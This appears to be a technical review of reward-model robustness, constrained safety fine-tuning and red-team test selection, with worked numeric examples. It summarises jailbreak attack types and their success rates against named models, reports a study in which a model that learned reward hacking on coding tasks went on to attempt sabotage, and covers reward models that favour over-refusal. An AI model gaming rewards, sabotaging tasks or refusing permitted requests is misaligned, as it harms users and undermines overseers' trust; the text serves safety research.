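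The final score is an unweighted average of the six subset scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The leading model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on Focus, 96.7% on Safety and 66.3% on precise instruction following. All 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest on precise instruction following. The model with the highest Safety score, 96.9%, came fifteenth overall.

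Those 21 models scored between 88% and 97% on Safety. Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score on such items. A language model trained on that reward model would learn to refuse too much.

RM-Bench separates requests that a model should refuse from requests it should answer. Before any repair, the eight reward models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 89% to 98% on the hardest pairs when refusing was right, but only 45% to 86% when answering was right. The 20B InternLM2 model scored 95.7% when refusing was right and 51.8% when answering was.

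Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicts fairly well how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, they warn against choosing a reward model by its rank alone, because results can be much worse if the reward model and the language model come from different model families.

### The same pairs in different words

A reward model can correctly prefer one response over another but become less confident when someone rewords the prompt or the responses. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Auditor* for 26 reward models, using pairs of responses from RM-Bench. They changed the prompts in five ways (extra quotation marks, odd spacing, typing errors, a random username and a random link) and the responses in five ways (synonyms, more length, more formatting, translation, and translation with formatting).

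For each pair, they computed the reward model's probability that the better response wins, before and after the change. They then divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To see whether chance could explain the result, they randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often this produced an equally large effect.

On chat, 22 of the 26 reward models lost significant confidence under at least one change. Translating the responses caused a loss in all 22, and substituting synonyms caused one in 20. The models were much more stable on maths and code. On safety, they were fragile both for requests that a model should refuse and for requests it should answer. FsfairX, which was stable on code, was clearly vulnerable on safety. RewardBench 2's safety items exposed larger problems than RM-Bench's, and the combined effect was several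 times as large for the 20B InternLM2 model and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For requests that a model should refuse, reward models that were sensitive to changes in the prompt were usually sensitive to changes in the response too (rank correlation 0.90).

Zang and colleagues also tested whether this sensitivity affects training. They took five reward models with low sensitivity on chat and five with high, and trained two language models on each, one in ordinary conditions and one with altered prompts and responses. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the second language model did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in plain accuracy predicted this poorly (−0.261). Using only reward models with low or high sensitivity probably makes the correlation look stronger than it would be across all reward models, and the experiment covered only chat.

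The effect size is also an average, and it can understate a concentrated failure. If confidence falls by 0.8 on 5 pairs out of 100 and stays the same on the rest, the average drop is 0.04 and the effect size is about 0.23. If confidence instead falls by around 0.04 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the effect size is 1. The five large drops are probably the more serious safety problem.

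### Training on the worst reweighting of the pairs

Instead of repairing a reward model afterwards, a developer can train it to do well on hard pairs from the start. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply DRO to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They choose the reward model r that achieves

min over r of ( max over D of E_D[ −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ] ),

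where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and D any distribution within a distance ρ of the training data. Their main distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. So ρ is the share of the total weight that the opponent may move.

The program works on small batches:

1. Draw a batch of n pairs and compute the loss on each.
2. Find the weights within distance ρ of equal weighting that make the batch's loss as high as possible.
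3. Adjust the reward model to lower the weighted loss, and repeat with a new batch.

In step 2 the opponent takes weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the single pair with the highest loss. Unless ρ is close to 1, the resulting loss is

(1 − ρ) × (mean loss over the worst 1 − ρ of the batch) + ρ × (largest loss in the batch).

This can concentrate more weight on a single pair than a tail average, which caps every pair's weight. In a batch of 16 with ρ = 0.2, the worst pair gets 4.2 times its normal weight, and with ρ = 0.4 it gets 7.4 times. In preference data, that pair may well be a labelling error or a minority view.

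When the reward is a linear function of fixed features, Mandal and colleagues prove that the method gets within about ε of the best possible worst-case loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², with batches of roughly the same order. Real reward models aren't linear, so the experiments matter more. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 400,000 preference pairs and tested them on the original RewardBench. These are averages over five runs:

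| ρ | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best average was 0.6 points above standard training, with a standard error of about half a point on each figure. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning, while Chat-Hard, already the weakest category, got worse. Liu and colleagues also took their 419 general pairs from Chat-Hard, and many of those pairs include a fluent answer that misses the request. With the larger Mistral-7B, the average fell at every value of ρ, and at ρ = 0.2 Chat-Hard fell from 61.4% to 56.1%.

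Mandal and colleagues highlight a gain of 23.4 points on one set of maths problems, but it comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. The average over five runs at that setting fell by more than 11 points.

A method that protects against the worst case can lower a reward model's score on its worst test category, because the worst case is defined over reweightings of the training pairs. The method gives more weight to training pairs with high loss, and these need not resemble the test pairs in Chat-Hard. Group DRO at least puts its weight on named categories.

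Mandal and colleagues apply the same reweighting to direct preference optimization, with better results. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1.0 on data like its training data, and from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4 on one outside dataset, MT-Bench. With Mistral-7B, accuracy on HHH Alignment, a dataset about helpful, honest and harmless answers, rose from 75.5% to 80.6%. But results were uneven in a smaller Gemma run that was scored by subset. At ρ = 1.0, the overall score rose from 50.3% to 57.0%, while accuracy on fluent answers with factual errors fell from 48.9% to 34.0%.

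### Mean or minimum over several reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The developer can take the mean score or the minimum, which is high only if every reward model scores the response highly.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Flawed, fools one model | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
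| Flawed, fools all three | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The mean score ranks both flawed responses above the sound one. The minimum score ranks the response that only one model overrates below the sound one, but still ranks the response that all three overrate above it. Under the minimum, a good response can also rank low because a single reward model scores it too low. The models' scores also need a common scale. Preference pairs determine only the differences between a model's scores, so if one model's scores all happen to be 5 points lower than the others', the minimum is just that model's score.

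Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, provided early evidence for using the lowest score that any reward model in an ensemble gives a response. They used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. When they picked the best of many responses, taking the minimum score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models almost eliminated overoptimization, in which further optimization makes responses worse, and improved final quality by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization, and combining either method with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it.

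Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models work better when their members come from different pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning, and that both kinds beat a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors, such as overrating answers written as lists. Another option is to average the reward models' parameters into one model. Ramé and colleagues found that this held up better on unfamiliar data than combining scores, although Mandal and colleagues argue that merging fails even under mild distribution shifts.

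Shared errors limit how much adding reward models can help. If each of five reward models overrates 20% of flawed responses, independently of the others, all five overrate only about 0.03% of flawed responses. But if every model overrates the same 10% of flawed responses, adding more models of the same kind can't bring the share that all of them overrate below 10%.

The RewardHackBench results suggest that both situations occur. On invented sources, accuracy ranged from 34% to 98% across the eight models, so an ensemble would probably include some that detect them. On answers that leave out part of a legal test, seven of the eight scored below 70% and the best scored 79%, even though the models come from several families. The models could still be getting different pairs wrong, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone. A developer can check this by recording every model's result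 on every pair and counting the pairs that all of them get wrong.

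## Training the model under a safety constraint

A reward model that combines helpfulness and harmlessness lets a gain in one make up for a loss in the other. Some developers therefore train a separate model on judgements of harm and limit the harm score while training for helpfulness.

Most work of this kind builds on Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their annotators ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings gave a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels gave a cost model C, whose score is above zero for responses it considers unsafe and below zero for safe ones. Training then looks for the model that achieves

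maximum E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response and d is an optional safety margin. With d = 0, the average cost must not be above zero.

Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter rule, that every response must have a cost of zero or less. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response meets a rule, while an average is easy to estimate from samples. To enforce the limit, the program maximizes R − λC, raising the multiplier λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

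### Safety compensation

The weakness of this rule is that very safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model passes, although its second response is unsafe. A third response with a cost of +5 would raise the mean to zero, and the model would still pass with two of its three responses unsafe.

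The scale of the costs makes this worse. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model partly as a classifier, so 1/(1 + exp(−C)) is roughly its estimated probability that a response is harmful. That probability is 99.3% at a cost of 5, 50% at 0, 0.7% at −5 and 0.005% at −10. Moving a response from −5 to −10 barely changes the probability of harm, but it lowers the average cost, and so raises the −λC term, as much as moving another response from 5 to 0. If it is easier for the model to make a refusal more emphatic than to stop giving a harmful answer, training will tend to produce more emphatic refusals.

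Peng and colleagues tested this with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. They chose training prompts on which the model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF's constraint was therefore already met, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training. With their own method, only a few responses in each batch were still unsafe.

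### Penalizing only the positive part

That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces C in the penalty with max(C, 0). The costs of −10 and +5 become penalties of 0 and 5, and the only way to lower the total is to fix the second response. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of prompts, generate a response to each, and compute its reward and cost.
2. Separate the safe responses (cost of zero or less) from the unsafe ones.
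3. Update the model to raise the reward of the safe responses. For the unsafe ones, raise the reward minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a cap, and go back to step 1.

Here λ never falls, because max(C, 0) can't be negative. Its mean is zero only if every response is safe, so requiring a mean of zero is equivalent to the strict rule that Dai and colleagues gave up. In the proof, λ can grow without limit, but in the experiments it stopped at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, so a large enough gain in reward could still outweigh a violation.

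| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model (%) | Safe, by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

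After Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's average cost was 12.5 points below the limit, yet more than 9% of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. With RePO, the share was about 4%. RePO also raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

RePO also lowered the average cost, so it did more than spread the same amount of safety more evenly. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared a model they had trained with one that Dai and colleagues had released, and the two training runs may have differed in other ways. RePO's advantage was larger in the Llama comparison, which is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both versions with the same reward and cost models, although at different learning rates.

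The last two columns differ in both prompts and judge. For the first, Peng and colleagues used test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the training prompts, and judged the responses with the cost model that had guided training. The second, which they call the GPT-4 evaluation, used 100 of those test prompts and 418 from four other sets. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe.

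Most of the drop seems to come from the prompts. On the 100 prompts from the familiar dataset, GPT-4o rated 94% of the RePO model's responses safe and 81% of the Safe RLHF model's, not far from the cost model's figures. Scores on the other sets were much lower:

| Alpaca-7B, safe by GPT-4o (%) | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| Malicious instructions | 66.3 | 84.7 |
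| Controversial topics | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| Hateful speech | 42.7 | 66.7 |
| Physical safety | 22.0 | 49.0 |

The physical safety prompts ask for bad practical advice, such as a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. The RePO model handled barely half of them safely, which you can't tell from its overall score of 72.03%. It still did more than twice as well as the Safe RLHF model, so the rectified penalty helped even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

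RePO stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but it still averages the penalties, so many small violations can outweigh one severe one. Suppose two models each give 100 responses. The first gives one unsafe response with a penalty of 20, and the second gives 30 borderline responses with a penalty of 1 each. The other responses incur no penalty, so the average penalties are 0.2 and 0.3. If the models' rewards are equal, RePO's objective favors the first, though a developer worried about the worst harms might well prefer the second. Averaging over only the worst 1% of responses would reverse the ranking, because the average penalty would be 20 for the first model and 1 for the second.

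### What later methods limit

Later methods differ mainly in which statistic of the costs they limit. Suppose half of a model's responses cost −10 and the other half +5, and the limit is zero:

| Statistic | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −2.5 | Passes |
| Positive part of the mean cost | 0 | Passes |
| 90% upper confidence bound on the mean, 4,000 responses | −2.35 | Passes |
| Mean of the positive parts | 2.5 | Fails |
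| Tail average over the worst 10% | 5 | Fails |

The second and fourth rows look almost the same but have opposite results. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use the second in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They average the costs first, then apply a fixed penalty to any excess over the limit d, max(E[C] − d, 0). They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the average cost within any chosen distance of the limit. They state that this enforces safety on average and not for each response, and argue that constraining every response would make training brittle and let the largest violation dominate it.

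In their method, safe responses offset unsafe ones less than the table suggests, because they also replaced the cost model with a classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1. No response can score far below zero and cancel out unsafe ones, and the average is roughly the share of responses that the classifier considers unsafe. With d = 0.1, a model that responded unsafely to half of its prompts would fail, but one that did so for 5% would pass, even if those were all the prompts in one category. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's responses in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary and jailbreak prompts.

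**High-confidence constraints.** An average measured on a sample may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep some prompts out of training and use them for a final test. With m test responses, the model passes only if

mean cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. During training it uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint so that the model will probably pass.

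The experiment allowed a 10% probability of returning a model over the limit, and none of the 30 trials did so. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 trials would succeed only about 4% of the time, so this is decent evidence that the guarantee holds. In a separate experiment with one run per setting, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met limits of −9 and −12.

The guarantee still concerns the average cost. In the table's example, 4,000 test responses are enough to establish with high confidence that this average is below zero, even though half of the responses are unsafe. More data would increase that confidence without reducing the share of unsafe responses. The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection,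 or that such requests may become more common.

**Stochastic dominance.** Another approach compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training. One distribution of costs is at least as safe as another, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, if its cost is no higher at any quantile: the median is no higher, the 90th percentile is no higher, and so on. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, turn this into a training constraint,

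∫ w(q) × max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is the weight on that quantile and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights count all quantiles alike. Putting all the weight on the highest-cost quantiles makes the constraint concern the tail average.

This constraint adds up the improvements and ignores the quantiles that got worse, so meeting it doesn't guarantee dominance, as they acknowledge. Suppose the old model's cost is −10 half the time and +5 the other half, and the new model's is −40 and +15. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.5 × 30 = 15. This is above their κ of 10, so the new model meets the constraint even though the cost of the unsafe half has risen from 5 to 15. With all the weight on the worst half, the improvement is zero and the new model fails the constraint.

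Their results also favour weighting the tail. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with seven weightings and three random seeds each:

| Method | Safe responses, by cost model (%) |
|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55 |
| Safe RLHF | 93 |
| Dominance, one quantile only | 88 |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92 |
| Dominance, tail average | 97 |

The other four weightings, which put more weight on higher costs, scored 94% to 96%. The tail-average version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but fewer unsafe responses, so a developer who compared only average costs would have chosen the less safe model. The reward model rated the tail-average version somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench's harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the tail-average version's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. This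 advantage is much smaller than the cost model's figures suggest.

**Tail-average objectives.** Developers can also train directly on the tail average, without a separate constraint. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compare models trained with different values of α, the fraction of worst responses that counts. On a task of reducing harm, with a language model of only 70 million parameters, the average scores were as follows (the score is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is safer):

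| Trained with | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst tenth gave much better results in the tail and slightly better results over most of the distribution. But on a task of completing film reviews in a positive tone, training with α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score on the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowered the score on the other 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, although the results varied a lot between runs.

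The paper's main contribution is a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. On the harm task, the model scored 8.54 on the worst 20% and 9.19 on the worst 80%, close to the scores of separate models trained for each level. A medical service could use a small α and a creative-writing tool a larger one.

The objective averages the scores of the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over all prompts, so high scores on some prompts can still offset low scores on others. If the worst responses average 9 on each of nine prompts and −5 on a tenth, the overall score is 7.6 despite the failures on the tenth. To prevent this, the objective would also have to count only the lowest-scoring prompts or categories, or only the single lowest.

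### Adding rewards before comparing responses

Averages also come into training when the program turns scores into updates, whatever the objective. The common reinforcement learning method GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and the update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first.

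*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how adding rewards together before normalizing them loses information. Suppose each response scores 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for following the required format. In one group of two responses, the total scores are 0 and 1. In another, they are 0 and 2. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, so the model learns no more from a response that meets both goals than from one that meets only one.

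GDPO computes the advantage separately for each reward and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41. GDPO then normalizes over the whole batch so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is simpler and also separates these two cases, but it did not improve the format score in a test on tool use.

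On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and more responses stayed within the length limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on maths, code and tool use, but not on safety.

Opposing rewards can still cancel out under GDPO. Suppose one response is helpful but unsafe, another is safe but unhelpful, and each earns one point. GRPO gives both responses an advantage of zero. GDPO gives them +0.71 and −0.71 for helpfulness and the reverse for safety, so each response's total is again zero. With equal weights, the advantages also cancel for three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one goal and (0, 0, 1) for the other, although the paper suggests that GDPO would separate them.

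Weighting safety more heavily would break the tie, but Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model may concentrate on the easy one almost regardless of the weights. They got better results by giving the reward for the easier goal only when the model's score on the harder one reached a threshold. A developer could apply this to safety by giving an unsafe response no credit for helpfulness.

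### Tasks that drop out of the average

In GRPO, if all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This affects some tasks much more than others. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time on one task and 2% of the time on another, and eight responses are sampled for each prompt. About 99% of prompts in the first task will produce both right and wrong answers, compared with 15% in the second. If the training data contains the same number of prompts from each task, the second task supplies only 13% of the prompts the model learns from.

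*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious remedy, group DRO with tasks as groups, doesn't work when applied directly to GRPO. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, but GRPO's loss can be zero both when every answer to a prompt is wrong and when every answer is right, so a task the model fails completely can get no more weight than one it has mastered. Even with the right weights, discarding the uninformative prompts leaves the training batch short of examples from the weakest tasks.

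Their method changes two steps:

1. It sets the task weights from the actual rewards and from how much each task is improving, instead of from GRPO's loss alone.
2. It keeps sampling until the useful prompts in each batch match those weights.

Training strictly for the worst task moved almost all the weight to one task, where it stayed until another became worse. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, got almost no weight after the first steps. The rule therefore includes the improvement term, which gives a task more weight when it has stopped improving, even if it isn't the worst.

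On reasoning tasks, Multi-Task GRPO's accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than GRPO's and 6 points higher than that of DAPO, a variant that already discards uninformative prompts and draws new ones. Its average accuracy remained competitive. With three tasks, it needed half as many training steps to reach 50% accuracy on the worst one.

The same problem could affect safety training if developers treated categories of harm as tasks. If the model complied with every harmful request in a category and every response got the same low score, GRPO would produce no update from that category. An update would require at least one safe response in the group, or a score that distinguishes bad responses from worse ones.

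### Responses and prompts that training never sees

Training can also miss a harmful response because it is rare. If a model gives that response to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, eight samples will include it less than 0.1% of the time. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers a response's probability only when it samples that response. As the model improves, it produces fewer harmful responses to learn from. Training on the tail average has this problem too, because the worst responses in a sample may all be harmless.

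Their remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce responses that the first model is likely to give and the reward model scores poorly. It then lowers the first model's probability of giving those responses while continuing ordinary reward training. In a toy experiment, a small model had to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe continued to lower it, with nearly the same average reward. In larger experiments, with models of up to about a billion parameters, RePULSe also had a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad responses.

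RePULSe searches for rare responses to the prompts it is given, so it can't make up for missing prompts. Tail averages, group DRO and any other method that reweights the data can't either, because a missing case has no weight to raise. What a model learns from other prompts may carry over to the missing ones, as it partly did from PKU-SafeRLHF to the physical safety prompts, but the training objective doesn't measure whether it does.

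Anthropic encountered this problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. After safety training on ordinary chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and carries out many steps on its own. Using a wider variety of prompts in safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

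## Selecting red-team test cases

Much of the variety in safety-training prompts comes from red-teaming. Automated attackers can write far more adversarial prompts than a developer can train on or rerun after every update, so the developer has to choose which ones to keep. Choosing by attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce a harmful response, may result in a collection that tests one weakness many times, because prompts with high success rates often succeed for the same reason.

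### Ten weaknesses, three test sets

Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, and each test set has one prompt aimed at each of them.

| Test set | Weaknesses exposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| C | 9 and 10 | 20% |

A developer with room for two sets who goes by success rate keeps A and B. Together they expose six weaknesses, which A already exposes alone. A and C expose eight, although C has the lowest success rate. (Lexicase selection would pick A in 75% of draws, C in 25% and B never.)

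A practical rule is to start with the set that exposes the most weaknesses, then keep adding whichever set exposes the most new ones. The rule doesn't always find the best combination, but it exposes at least 63% as many weaknesses as the best combination of the same size. It requires the whole score matrix, because the three success rates don't show that B repeats A. No selection rule helps with weaknesses 7 and 8, because none of the sets exposes them.

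Real attacks overlap in much the same way. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, using 36 settings of a type of attack called bijection learning. The six settings with the highest success rates averaged 66% and together succeeded on 95 of the requests. A second set of six combined the strongest setting with five that succeeded only 15% to 28% of the time. This set averaged 31% but together succeeded on 96 requests.

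### Average, strongest type and any success

If A, B and C are three types of attack, their average success rate is 43%, the strongest type's rate is 60%, and at least one type succeeds on 80% of the weaknesses. All three numbers are correct summaries of the same results. The differences can be much larger in practice, as Maple and colleagues found with bijection learning and with PAIR, another type of attack, which they ran in nine settings:

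| Attack | Model | Average setting (%) | Strongest setting (%) | Any setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 69 | 88 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6 | 75 | 93 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 15.9 | 81 | 100 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1 | 52 | 85 |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 17 | 43 |

On Mistral-7B, PAIR looks like the more dangerous attack by average success rate, and bijection learning looks more dangerous by the other two summaries.

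The average success rate depends on which attacks the tester includes. Fifteen of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded against Mistral-7B, and leaving them out would raise the average from 15.9% to 27.3% without any change in the model. An average over many attacks can also hide one that almost always works, and an attacker who knows about that one has no reason to use the others. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 35 types of attack, which succeeded 22.9% of the time on average. The strongest type succeeded 99% of the time, but leaving it out would have lowered the average by only about two points. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the average was 13.4% and the strongest type reached 75%, while 11 types never succeeded.

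The success rate of the strongest attack type leaves out the requests on which only other types succeed. Maple and colleagues found that these made up 18% to 33% of all requests. The strongest type also differs between models. An attack called Mousetrap succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and on none to Claude Haiku 4.5, while another, MML, succeeded on 4.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 75% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who kept only the prompts that worked best on one of these models would have a very poor test of the other.

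**The any-success rate** is closest to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In an earlier comparison they examined, one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request and the second from a single response, so the comparison didn't show which attack was better.

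Even a smaller difference in attempts can reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. An attack that could draw up to 25 responses per request beat one that drew a single response by 32 percentage points. When each could draw at most five, the second attack led by 50 points. (The change also reduced the first attack's number of separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

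The any-success rate also counts a request the same whether attacks succeeded on it in one of 36 settings or in all 36. The success rates of the separate attack types aren't enough to calculate the any-success rate, because they don't show how much the successes overlap. The two strongest attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 75% and 74% of requests, so the any-success rate could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

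### Attackers that repeat themselves

An automated attacker rewarded only for success has the same incentive as the developer who kept A and B. If it succeeds 90% of the time on weakness 1 and 20% on weakness 9, it gets the most reward by attacking weakness 1 every time.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much variety an attacker loses this way. In three runs, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for 12 rounds, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. Tava then divided this average by the untrained attacker's average to get the share of variety that remained.

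By the end, that share was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs. The attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%. The share of requests on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded had reached 100%, so it could no longer show changes in the attacker. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% in the last few updates. A defender trained on such attacks gets many examples of the same kind of failure.

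The loss of variety may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the variety remained. Tava also chose when to stop training after seeing interim results and didn't compare the results with training on a different reward, so the experiment doesn't establish what caused the decline.

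An attack can be both successful and varied, though. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a similar measure, the average distance between the embeddings of all the prompts that succeeded against GPT-5.2:

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99.0 | 0.820 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5 | 0.174 |
| X-Teaming | 75.5 | 0.795 |
| PAIR | 38.5 | 0.787 |
| SeqAR | 25.0 | 0.087 |
| CipherChat | 14.5 | 0.055 |

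EvoSynth and Mousetrap have almost the same success rate, but one produces far more varied prompts than the other, so a developer has to measure success rate and variety separately. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend varied attacks for discovering weaknesses and repetitive ones for testing known weaknesses.

### Archives with one best prompt per cell

Another way to keep variety is to let prompts compete only with others of the same kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with ten risk categories, such as self-harm or fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells keeps the most effective prompt found so far for that combination, known as the elite. The search works as follows:

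1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, and pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose elites are weak.
2. Have a language model adapt the prompt to the chosen cell, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Send the new prompt to the model under test.
4. Have a judge model compare the response with the response to the cell's elite, and keep the prompt that drew the more unsafe one.
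5. Return to step 1.

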